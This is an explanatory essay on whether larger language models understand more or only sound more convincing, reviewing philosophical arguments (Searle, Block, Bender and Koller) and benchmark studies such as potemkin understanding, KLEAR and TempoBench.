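# Can we measure whether larger language models understand more or only sound more convincing?

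## The worry and what would count as measuring it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers have improved them in large part by increasing their scale, which means the number of adjustable values in the model and the amount of data and computation used to set those values. Hardly anyone disputes that larger models write more fluently and answer more questions correctly than smaller ones, but people disagree about whether the improvement reflects greater understanding. A student who does well in an oral exam may understand the subject, or may only have learned to talk like someone who does. Some critics of scaling think language models are like a student who has only learned to talk that way, and that increasing scale mostly makes them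 better at it.

Language models beat people at some hard tasks and fail at others that people find easy. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes two reactions to this uneven record. One is that nothing could succeed at such hard tasks without genuine understanding. The other is that nothing could fail so badly if it had any genuine understanding.

The critics' worry comes in three claims:

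1. As models grow, their output becomes more convincing.
2. Their understanding does not keep pace.
3. Errors therefore become harder for people to notice.

Each claim needs its own evidence. How convincing a text is depends on its readers, so researchers have to ask them. Understanding is a property of the model, and testing whether it grows with size requires giving smaller and larger models tasks that depend on it. To learn whether errors get harder to notice, researchers have to show people wrong answers from smaller and larger models and count how many they catch.

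Errors can become harder to notice even as a model's understanding grows, because a model that no longer makes easy mistakes makes only hard ones, which are also hard for readers to spot. Less noticeable errors therefore do not by themselves show that understanding has failed to keep pace with how convincing the model sounds. Comparing their pace is also difficult because the two have no common unit, so nobody can say that a model's prose improved by ten and its understanding by four. Narrower questions can be answered, such as whether understanding rises with scale at all, on which tasks it does, and whether people accept a larger share of the wrong answers when they come from larger models.

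"Understanding" here means being able to use the structure of a subject correctly across varied and new cases. A simulation of understanding is output that looks like understanding but comes from a process that fails when the case changes. Neither definition involves a claim about conscious experience.

### How a language model is made

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The arithmetic depends on the model's parameters, billions of values that training adjusts. Training compares the model's prediction with the token that actually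 follows in a passage, shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text, the training data. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that the result is an approximation of how language tends to continue in a given context, not a table of stored replies.

After this stage, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore add post-training, which shapes how the model answers. They train it on instructions paired with good responses. They also ask people to compare the model's answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. In mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, they can reward correctness directly, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one (van Duijn,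 van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*).

Rewarding the answers people prefer rewards anything raters like, including a confident manner in an answer they have failed to see is wrong, whereas an automatic checker rewards only correct answers. So if larger models sound more convincing, the cause may be how developers post-trained them, and a comparison of model sizes has to hold post-training constant to isolate the effect of size. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so no one can remove the manner afterwards and examine what remains.

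Many recent models also work through a problem in text before answering, which developers call thinking. This improves results on tasks that involve logic but takes more computation per answer. The same model can therefore perform very differently when tested with and without thinking.

A hallucination is a confident statement that is false or has no basis. Training a model to predict the next token makes it likely to produce plausible text. That text is often true, since much of the training text is true, but on a point the training text barely covers, the model can produce a plausible falsehood just as fluently.

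Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark loses much of its value if its questions or answers appear in the training data, a problem called contamination. Contamination is hard to rule out because the training data include a large part of the internet and companies often do not disclose their sources. Some benchmark makers therefore keep a set of questions private.

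### Whether good answers could ever settle it

Philosophers argued about whether any performance could prove understanding well before large language models existed. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing he could not read and a rule book in English, which let him match the symbols by shape and hand other Chinese symbols back out. Unknown to him, the people outside regard what they pass in as a story with questions about it, and what he returns as answers. With good enough rules, his answers would be as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and his answers in the two languages look equally good from the outside, but he understands only the English. Since he has done everything a computer running the program would do, Searle concluded that running a program is never by itself enough for understanding.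 He added that we have no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched.

Searle anticipated several replies. One is that the man is only a part, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Another reply is that a program would understand if it ran in a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle said the camera's signals would just be more symbols to the man in the room. A third is that a program would understand if it simulated every firing neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the neurons with water pipes and valves, which the man opens and shuts by following the rule book, and saw no understanding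 there either. A fourth is that we also judge other people's understanding by their behaviour. Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do.

Searle's answer to the systems reply is the weakest of these. Even if the man doesn't understand Chinese, a process inside him might. Searle said the part of the man that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which, but this repeats the claim his critics deny.

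If Searle is right, neither testing a model's behaviour nor inspecting its internals would show whether it understands, since an inspector would find only more program. But his argument covers only part of understanding. He wrote in a note that understanding implies both having mental states and those states being true or successful, and his paper deals only with having them. People who test language models measure success and leave mental states aside. The room passes every test by stipulation, so on a functional definition it understands Chinese. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to think the definition misses part of what "understanding" means, but no reason to doubt that a model which fails when the case varies differs from one which does not.

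Block's 1981 paper, *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, drew a narrower conclusion. It argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Suppose that a large team writes down every conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions make sense, and stores the list in a machine. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one and prints its next line. It answers sensibly for the whole hour, whatever the judge types, yet Block gave it "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers supplied all the cleverness. He inferred that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. So Block, unlike Searle, leaves a way to settle the matter, by looking inside the system. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes even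 this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the process behind it, reveals its lack of intelligence.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimated that if there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour of conversation takes a hundred sentences, the list would need 10<sup>1500</sup> entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that a counterexample only has to be logically possible to defeat a definition. That is fair for definitions, but the size of the list matters more when assessing a real model, because billions of parameters cannot hold such a list. A model that succeeds across a wide enough range of unfamiliar cases is therefore not looking up its answers.

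Block also mentioned a smaller design that combines a modest stock of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program of the 1960s. That program looked for key words such as "father" and replied with stock phrases. It took about two hundred lines of code, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. This mixture of remembered text and tricks is much closer than a complete list to what critics suspect in a language model, so a useful test has to be able to detect it.

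In 2020, Bender and Koller argued against language models in particular, holding that a system trained on the form of language alone cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes. In their story, which van Duijn and colleagues retell, two people on separate islands talk through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help against a bear, it gives itself away because it has had no contact with the things the words refer to.

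The octopus story states the critics' doubt about scale as a principle. Unlike the imitation in Searle's room, the octopus's imitation is detected. The story implies that an imitation will fail when the situation is new, which is a prediction about behaviour. The bear would make a poor test today because the training data contain plenty of advice about bears. A fair test needs a situation that the data do not cover.

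The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, who described language models as combining linguistic forms by probability, without reference to meaning. Lin points out that this was one part of a broad critique of scale, the origins of training data and the harms of synthetic text, and that the phrase became a general theory of language models only when people took it out of that context. The phrase accurately describes how models begin, as predictors of the next token, but it is a mistake to infer from the training objective what the finished system can do. Keller and Eisenmann similarly object to the argument that such a simple objective can produce only memorised patterns. Both objections leave open whether models understand, so that question has to be investigated.

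Van Duijn and colleagues collect three further replies to the sceptics. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which text can teach. Most people who understand quarks or prime numbers, for example, have never perceived one. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that speakers can refer to things they have never encountered, such as the Andromeda galaxy, because they belong to a community that uses the word, and that models may inherit reference from the same community. Pavlick argues that thought experiments alone cannot settle the question and that researchers need to examine the models' internal representations. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half of respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

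### Whether anyone can do without the concept

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) divides the present debate into three camps. Anthropomorphisers apply words like "understanding" to language models without reservation. Deflationists want only mathematical or statistical vocabulary, such as "matrix multiplication" or "pattern-matching". Indifferentists think it doesn't matter whether models understand as long as their outputs are good. Queloz and Beckmann join none of these camps. They think we need the concept of understanding but that it needs adjusting, because many parallel mechanisms contribute to a model's answers.

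They call their case against the deflationists and the indifferentists the reintroduction argument. A doctor consults a model about a puzzling patient, and the model proposes an unusual diagnosis. She has to decide whether to trust it. Advice to care only about good outputs doesn't help, because she doesn't know whether this output is good. A mathematical description of the model doesn't help either, since it fits equally well whether the diagnosis is brilliant or ludicrous. If she thinks of the model as matching patterns, she must ask whether it matches patterns that follow the causes of the disease or patterns in medical prose. She could turn to the model's track record, say 95% on a benchmark of diagnoses, but a model can reach 95% by shortcuts, and her patient is unusual. She could look only at its record on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on what the disease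 is. She therefore needs to know something about the process that produced the answer. Whatever she asks about that process turns out to be something that philosophers have proposed as a mark of understanding, so she reintroduces the concept even if she doesn't use the word.

The deflationist has a decent answer, though. Queloz and Beckmann concede that the mathematical description is correct, and that a deflationist may speak of "structure-tracking pattern-matching" and trust a model for having it. They object that the phrase then serves the same purpose as "understanding" did. But two different concepts can guide a practical decision in the same way. A pharmacologist who wonders whether a drug will help an untested kind of patient also looks past the track record to the mechanism, without attributing understanding to the drug. "Understanding" ordinarily implies someone who understands.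 A deflationist can reject that implication and still distinguish robust processes from fragile ones.

The reintroduction argument does make that difference unavoidable, whatever we call it. Anyone deciding when to rely on an answer needs to know whether the process that produced it will also work in the next case. We don't need to settle the dispute over the word "understanding" before measuring, because both sides would have to run the same tests.

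### What a test would have to show

Understanding can be tested if it is defined by function, as correct use across varied and new cases, because an experimenter can say in advance which failures would show its absence. If it is defined by conscious experience, the experimenter has nothing to look for, since a system without the experience could give all the same answers. Asking the model about its experience helps little, because it learned from text in which people describe their own. Van Duijn and colleagues report that researchers generally regard such self-reports as weak evidence of consciousness and have no agreed way of finding it in a model's internal representations.

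A functional definition also allows degrees of understanding, which we need in order to ask whether larger models understand more. Searle insisted that a computer's understanding is zero, so on his view a larger model could not understand more than a smaller one. Freeborn treats understanding as a scale, from a system that has only memorised its data to one with a compact internal model of the subject that predicts well under many conditions.

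Philosophers still disagree about which function matters. Some hold that to understand something is to grasp what it depends on. Queloz and Beckmann explain that, for the doctor's model, this means checking whether its answers change in the way the facts would if someone intervened on the disease. Others emphasise a cluster of abilities that carry over from one case to another. The matching test is to vary the details of a case while keeping its structure, then move on to cases that are new in some relevant way. The working definition of understanding as correct use across varied cases is closest to this view. A third group looks for connections, such as whether the diagnosis fits the model's answers to separate questions about the disease's course, complications and treatment. Coherence alone is probably the weakest evidence of the three, since a set of answers can be consistent and entirely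 wrong. Incoherence is more informative, because contradictory answers cannot all be right.

The remaining account treats understanding as compression, the replacement of many cases by a rule. Freeborn states the idea with a formula. Let *D* be the data, *H* a hypothesis about them, and *L* the length in bits of the shortest way to write something down. The hypothesis compresses the data if

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*),

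that is, if writing down the rule, plus whatever details the rule leaves open, takes less space than listing the data. A lookup table saves nothing, since it grows with every case. Tycho Brahe had accurate tables of planetary positions and could predict by filling the gaps between them. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from ellipses, and in Freeborn's view he understood more. Compression is not sufficient, however. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them has also found a short rule, which will fail on a beach. And since nobody can simply read the rule off a large network, researchers have mostly argued about substitutes, such as whether a model generalises or memorises.

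All such tests face the problem of construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Keller and Eisenmann give an example of how a test can overstate or understate a model's understanding. Psychologists test whether children can track other people's beliefs with stories such as one about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", asking what a person who finds the bag believes is in it. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, passed. In 2023 Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, but the model often still answered as if the label had fooled them. It had apparently passed the original test without tracking beliefs. In 2025 Pi and colleagues found that many of these errors disappeared when the story said that the person could see inside the bag, so Ullman's version had partly measured knowledge of what transparency implies.

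A model can therefore score poorly despite having an ability or score well without it, and the wording of a question or the required answer format can be enough to cause either result. A score may also depend heavily on the tools connected to the model. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

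Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence that help narrow down the explanations of a score. The first is behavioural: researchers look at the model's answers, which are stronger evidence if they stay correct when the question is altered. At the second level, representations, researchers check whether the model's internal activity contains the relevant facts, such as where a character in a story believes an object is. At the third, mechanism, they change that activity and see whether the answer changes too. Together, the three kinds of evidence make a strong case that a test has measured the intended ability. Evidence about mechanisms is scarce, mainly because it requires access to a model's parameters, which limits most such research to small models and narrow tasks.

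Most of what we know about the largest models therefore comes from their answers to questions, often in formats designed for people. Teachers can use short exams because students misunderstand a subject in familiar ways, and a few well-chosen questions, which some researchers call keystones, catch nearly all of these misunderstandings. A model may misunderstand the subject in different ways, so the same questions may miss its errors.

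## Testing whether a model can use a concept it can explain

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. Researchers then asked it to fill in the last word of the third line in a verse whose first line ended in "out". It chose "soft". When they asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they do not.

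*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that no person would give this combination of answers. Someone who knows the rhyme scheme and can hear that two words don't rhyme will not offer them as a rhyme. The paper calls such failures potemkins, after the fake facades of Potemkin villages. If potemkins are common, a good explanation is poor evidence of understanding, especially from a system trained on textbooks, which contain many good explanations.

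### How a model could pass an exam that no confused person would pass

Their argument gives an exact form to the idea of keystones, the few questions that catch nearly every human misunderstanding. Let *X* be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept. For the concept of a haiku, *X* contains poems and attempted definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function

*f* : *X* → {0, 1},

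which marks each string as a valid use of the concept (1) or an invalid one (0). One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. The set *F*<sub>h</sub> contains every interpretation that people actually hold, right or wrong. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of strings that separates the people who understand from those who don't:

if *f* is in *F*<sub>h</sub> and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

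Suppose people misunderstand haiku in just two ways. Some think the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and others accept any three lines that add up to 17. An examiner then needs only two poems. The first group will wrongly reject a 5-7-5 poem, and the second will wrongly accept a 6-6-5 poem. Any person who judges both correctly must have the right idea, because people have no other misunderstandings in this example. But suppose a model accepts 5-7-5 poems only when they mention nature, as many haiku do. If the examiner's 5-7-5 poem is about a frog, the model passes the test, even though it would reject a 5-7-5 poem that doesn't mention nature.

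This model has potemkin understanding, which Mancoridis and colleagues define as having an interpretation of a concept, *f*, that matches the correct interpretation, *f*\*, on every string in a keystone set but differs from it elsewhere. Each string the model gets wrong is a potemkin. They conclude that exams built for people are valid for models if *F*<sub>l</sub>, the set of interpretations models can have, is the same as *F*<sub>h</sub>, the set people can have. The exams would also be valid if models misunderstood concepts in ways people don't, as long as no model with such a misunderstanding could pass. But nobody has a list of the ways models misunderstand, so this weaker condition has to be tested concept by concept.

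A model that answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions correctly should answer about 95% of the other questions from the same exam correctly. Its score predicts success at other tasks that depend on the concept only if we also assume that there are no potemkins.

The definition is very strict, because a single wrong answer makes *f* differ from *f*\*. A model that misjudges one haiku in a thousand has potemkin understanding, and so would a person who made the same mistake, if the framework allowed for human slips. The interesting question is therefore how often models produce potemkins, not whether they ever do.

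### What models did with concepts they had defined

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models could use concepts they could define. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as Nash equilibrium) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They asked seven models to define each concept and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then gave each model three kinds of task on the concepts it had defined correctly. In classification, the model decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it wrote an instance under constraints, such as a haiku about friendship that uses the word "shield". In editing, it changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

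The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. Across the seven models it was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing.

These numbers are on different scales. Guessing gets half of yes-or-no classifications right, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make 1 correspond to guessing. A potemkin rate of 0.55 for classification means that models misjudged 27.5% of the examples. The other two rates are plain failure rates, both 40%. The version of the paper that Mancoridis and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning gives the overall classification rate as 0.44 in its main table but 0.55 in its appendix. The seven models' individual rates, which are the same in both versions, average 0.55, so 0.44 looks like a misprint.

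The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the doubling seems meant to make the numbers bigger. Doubling is a reasonable correction for guessing, since a model that guessed on yes-or-no questions would get about half of them right. But the doubled rate can mislead readers into thinking that models misjudged most of the examples. The post also wrongly halves all three failure rates, although the researchers had doubled only one, so it gives the rates for generation and editing as 20% instead of 40%.

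Splitting the results by domain reveals a more serious problem than the averages show. The figures below are the share of tasks failed, without doubling, averaged over the results that Mancoridis and colleagues give for each of the seven models.

| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

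Of the domains tested, models were worst at recognising psychological biases and best at writing examples of them. In game theory it was the other way round. If both tasks measured only a grasp of the concept, the domains should rank in roughly the same order on both.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The examples of biases were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Competent people differ over whether a stranger's post shows catastrophising, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. In game theory, a computer program checked the answers, and the constraints were strict. One task asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse),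 and sometimes every number in the table also had to be different. A student who understood Pareto optimality could still get this wrong if they didn't check the table. Each model also wrote only one example per concept, so its failure rate for generation in game theory is based on nine answers at most.

### Whether people would do any better

A stronger objection, made in the LessWrong post, is that people also recite definitions they can't use. Students memorise definitions to pass exams, and other people can give good examples of a concept they couldn't define. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to a human comparison group. They give examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept would not make. For instance, when asked for a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, GPT-4o gave one that breaks the rule it had just stated, that any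 two sides must together be longer than the third.

This objection weakens one of the paper's claims but supports another. The claim that models misunderstand in ways people don't needs a human baseline, and without one it rests on a few striking examples. If many people who can define a haiku can't write one, then a definition isn't a keystone even for people. But the objection supports the claim that matters for measuring a model's understanding, which is that a correct definition does not show that whoever gave it can use the concept.

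A teacher who distrusts a recited definition would also ask for worked examples. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated this with an initial test that required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They then counted a concept as understood if the model answered ten further questions about it correctly. They report that models did so 19% of the time after passing the definition alone, and 40% of the time after also getting four classifications right. The longer initial test is a better check of understanding, but models that pass it still fail the follow-up more often than not.

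Ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, though. A model that is right 72.5% of the time and errs at random would meet it only about 4% of the time. Models did much better than this, which suggests that they had some concepts more or less right and others badly wrong.

### Whether models agree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, such as that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or it might have no settled idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to write an instance or a non-instance of a concept. In a separate conversation, they showed the model its own text and asked whether it was an instance. They doubled the rate at which this answer disagreed with what the model had been asked to write, so 0 means perfect consistency and 1 is the score expected from random guessing.

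GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, which means they gave contradictory answers on about three examples in ten. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which generate reasoning before they answer, scored 0.03 and 0.04, or contradictions on at most about one example in fifty. (The conference version has 0.02 for o3-mini.) The framework's basic assumption therefore seems to fail for GPT-4o, because no single function *f* describes a model that gives different verdicts on the same string.

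R1, which thinks before answering, was more consistent than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, but it was hardly better at using the concepts. V3 scored 0.13 for inconsistency, three times as much as R1. R1 classified somewhat more accurately than V3 and did about equally well at generation, but it failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36% for V3. These results don't show that thinking eliminates potemkins.

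The researchers also built an automatic test that needs no hand-made examples. They took questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Whenever a model answered one correctly, they had it write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. They also had it write slightly wrong answers, which it should reject, so that it could not succeed by approving everything. In 31% of cases, the grade was not what it should have been, which gives a rate of 0.62 when doubled as before.

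Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the potemkin rate. If a model rejects its own answer, they reason, then either the answer or the rejection was wrong, and both show misunderstanding. When a model wrongly approves a wrong answer, the test misses it, so the true rate can only be higher. But this reasoning counts every mistake as a misunderstanding of the concept. In their example, Claude correctly answers a question about second cousins. It then writes a puzzle about two grandfathers who were brothers, gives the answer "third cousins", and rejects that answer when grading it. Claude may have a confused idea of cousins, or it may have miscounted generations. The figure is therefore a lower bound only on how often models make some kind of error.

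The two tests of self-consistency also rank models differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worst on the first but were among the three most consistent models on the second, while o3-mini was best on the first and worse than average on the second. The LessWrong post reports a similar mismatch but offers no explanation. At least one test must be measuring something other than a general tendency to hold coherent concepts.

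### Giving models the knowledge and varying what they must do with it

The seven models in the potemkin benchmark date from 2024 and early 2025, so its rates describe that generation. Later researchers tested newer models and improved the design by holding the required knowledge fixed. This ruled out the possibility that a model defines a concept correctly but fails a question because it lacks some other fact.

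*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) began with 7,340 multiple-choice questions from Korean exams and sorted them by how much a person must do with a fact after remembering it. Remembering was enough for 61.1% of them, so a high score on such exams mostly measures recall. Some of the harder questions require judging whether a case meets a rule's condition. In the hardest, two or more rules seem to apply and the test-taker must decide which one governs.

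Models do worse on the harder questions, but those questions also tend to require more specialised knowledge. To separate difficulty from knowledge, Kim and colleagues had a language model list the rules and facts behind an existing question and then write harder questions that required only those. With the list, 1.9% of the new questions required extra knowledge, compared with 20.4% when the model was only told to stay within the knowledge of the original question. After automatic and human checks, 287 new questions remained.

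They tested eight models on these questions. Thirty of the original questions had new versions at both harder levels, which let them compare the levels while holding the knowledge constant. No model scored higher when rules competed than when it only had to check a condition. A.X K1, a Korean model, fell from 51.7% to 21.7%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 93.3% to 81.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% at both levels.

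The researchers then supplied the relevant facts along with the question. On the condition-checking questions, this removed most of the errors, and every model but one reached at least 83.3%. On questions where rules competed, accuracy still ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. When the researchers also explained how the rules relate, for example which is the principle and which is the exception, every model improved by a further 2.9 to 15.3 points. So some of the remaining errors came from failing to work out how known rules fit together.

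Kim and colleagues also classified the errors of the three Korean models in the test. They counted an error as a knowledge failure if the model recalled a fact wrongly or never brought in the rule it needed, and as an application failure if it brought in the right rule but misapplied it. Application failures made up 37.3% of errors on the original questions, 60.0% on the condition-checking versions and 76.9% on those with competing rules. Another language model classified the errors by reading each model's written reasoning, so these percentages depend on how accurately it judged them.

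The absolute scores mean little because the researchers chose hard questions. They started from questions that at least two of the three Korean models had got wrong, and the automatic checks kept only new questions that a small OpenAI model also got wrong. The comparison between levels is more trustworthy because the same filter applied to both, but it uses only 30 matched sets. The gap has nearly closed for the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which correctly answered 92.3% of all 209 questions with competing rules without any help.

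*TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) holds knowledge fixed in another way, by putting everything a model needs into the question. Each question describes a small machine that moves between states according to its inputs and produces an output at each step. One example is a program that handles proposed changes to software. If a change passes its tests and a reviewer approves it, it goes to review, and from there it can only be merged. The first task is to work out each state and output from the inputs. The second is to say which inputs were necessary for an output that occurred. In the step that sent the change to review, both the passed tests and the approval were necessary. In the next step, no input was necessary, because every input would have led to the merge.

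DeepSeek-R1 simulated 96.0% of the steps correctly, but it identified the necessary inputs on 32.1% of the steps that had at least one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.6% and 32.8% on the same two measures. When models that don't think before answering misidentified the necessary inputs, over 94% of the time they had listed inputs that made no difference along with those that did.

The two tasks are not equally hard. Simulation means following one path through the machine, whereas finding the necessary inputs means working out what would have happened on many others, and the model gets credit only if its list is exactly right. If steps where no input mattered are included, R1's score rises to 69.8%. The gap between 96% and 32% therefore does not mean that two-thirds of the understanding is missing. It does show that a model can follow a set of rules almost perfectly and still be unreliable about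 what depends on what, knowledge that some philosophers regard as the core of understanding.

### Whether the gap is built into the design

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that the way developers build models leaves them able to explain procedures they can't carry out, and that neither greater scale nor better data will fix this. In the main example, Claude Sonnet 4 claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When Zhang asked how to compare decimals, it described the method correctly and used the same two numbers to illustrate it, this time getting the answer right.

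Zhang gives three reasons why a model can explain a method but fail to use it. First, the model represents a token such as "9.11" as a blend of all the contexts in which it occurs, including software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Second, the layers that produce the result of a calculation can only approximate it by fitting patterns. Third, training treats both descriptions of a method and examples of its use as text to predict, so nothing makes the model follow the description when it applies the method.

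The argument covers only models that answer without external tools and without working through the problem first. Zhang cites a proof that intermediate steps greatly extend what such a network can compute, but says they compensate for the flaw rather than cure it. This distinction matters little if understanding is defined functionally. People who use paper to do long division can still understand division. Similarly, if a model reliably gets varied cases right by writing out the steps, then the whole process, including the steps, can use the concept. Many recent models do write out steps, so Zhang's diagnosis applies mainly to models that answer at once.

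TempoBench gives another reason to doubt that the gap is fixed. Holzer and colleagues trained small models on examples of their own tasks. On a version of the necessary-inputs task that excluded steps where no input mattered, training raised the score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 0% to 12.3%, above Claude Sonnet 4.6's 8.2%. The original 0% partly reflects answers in a format the grader could not read, and 12.3% is still poor. But it would be surprising for training to move a small model past a far more capable one if the obstacle lay in the design the two models share.

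### Whether the gap closes as models grow

The potemkin benchmark can't isolate the effect of model size, because its models come from six developers, who trained them differently and in several cases haven't disclosed how large they are. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen2-VL (72 billion) are almost the same size but failed 43% and 62% of the generation tasks, respectively, so something other than size makes a large difference.

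*How Far Are We?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models of different sizes from one family. It used 97 problems from a Chinese contest in which postgraduates turn a practical question, such as how to track an aircraft by radar, into mathematics, solve it and check the result. Each model wrote a full report on each problem, and the researchers scored seven stages separately: identifying the problem, formulating it, making assumptions, building a mathematical model, solving it, writing the code and analysing the results.

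Alibaba's Qwen models got steadily better at identifying and formulating the problem as they grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, though the gains shrank with each increase in size. They hardly improved at solving, coding and analysis, and their scores there stayed low. Liu and colleagues examined the failures and found that the ideas were usually reasonable, but the reports lacked checkable solutions, working code and tests of the results.

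This is good evidence for the critics of scaling, since larger models described the problems better but were barely better at solving them. The study also shows that a reader could easily miss this. An older marking scheme, which rates reports on general qualities such as rigour and practicality, gave most of them between 6.5 and 8.5 out of 10, even when whole stages were deficient. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with expert judges was 0.012, compared with 0.673 for the stage-by-stage scheme.

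But the flat scores come only from models with up to 72 billion parameters, in a family released in 2024. The one larger Qwen model in the study, with 235 billion, is from a later generation, so its results mix the effects of size and newer training. All the models also followed the same fixed sequence of steps and rarely went back to fix an early mistake, which then spoiled every later step. Size might help more in a procedure that made the models check their work.

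Models can also make successful choices that they explain incorrectly. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had language models tune software and explain their choices. In one task, where the models could see little of what determined the outcome, their choices succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. In another, where they could see much more, their explanations were right 30 points more often than their choices succeeded. Two tasks are too few to tell whether visibility caused the difference. Still, the first result means that a wrong explanation is weak evidence that a model can't do the task it is explaining.

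Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, measured something similar for grammar in models of different sizes. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can test its grammar by comparing the probabilities of two sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and "Many details remains to be worked out". They can also ask the model which sentence is correct. Chen and Jumelet did both with more than 120,000 pairs in 101 languages. They call the difference in accuracy between the two tests the inarticulate gap, because a model that does better on the probability test has grammatical knowledge that it fails to show when asked.

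In the languages with the most text on the web, the gap between accuracy measured from probabilities and accuracy when asked shrank from 22.8 percentage points in Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 3.8 in the one with 27 billion. In languages with very little text, the gap was small at every size, but only because accuracy on probabilities was not much better than chance, which left little room for a drop when the models were asked. The largest model of the next generation, Gemma 4, did 6.2 points better when asked, averaged over all the languages. The gap reversed because post-training cut the model's accuracy on probabilities from 85.6% to 76.1%, while its accuracy when asked fell only from 84.4% to 82.3%. Chen and Jumelet tested only grammatical agreement and switched thinking off, so a model that could reason about the sentences first might do better when asked.

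The shrinking gap complicates any comparison of small and large models. In the best-covered languages, the largest Gemma 3 model's lead over the smallest was 19 points greater when Chen and Jumelet asked the models questions than when they measured the models' probabilities. Those extra 19 points reflect a better ability to answer the question, not a better grasp of grammar as measured by probabilities. Anyone who compared the two models only by asking them questions would overestimate how much more grammar the larger one had learned.

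## Altered problems and problems nobody had solved

In an old riddle, a car crash kills a father and injures his son. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's own son. The intended explanation is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and language models reliably give it. But Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues report in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) that models have also given this answer when the story says that the crash killed the boy's mother, or stresses that the surgeon is a man.

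A model can answer "his mother" to the original riddle either by working it out or by remembering it. A version in which the mother died in the crash can separate these two cases, because the obvious answer is then that the surgeon is the father. A model that still answers "his mother" is probably responding to the famous version.

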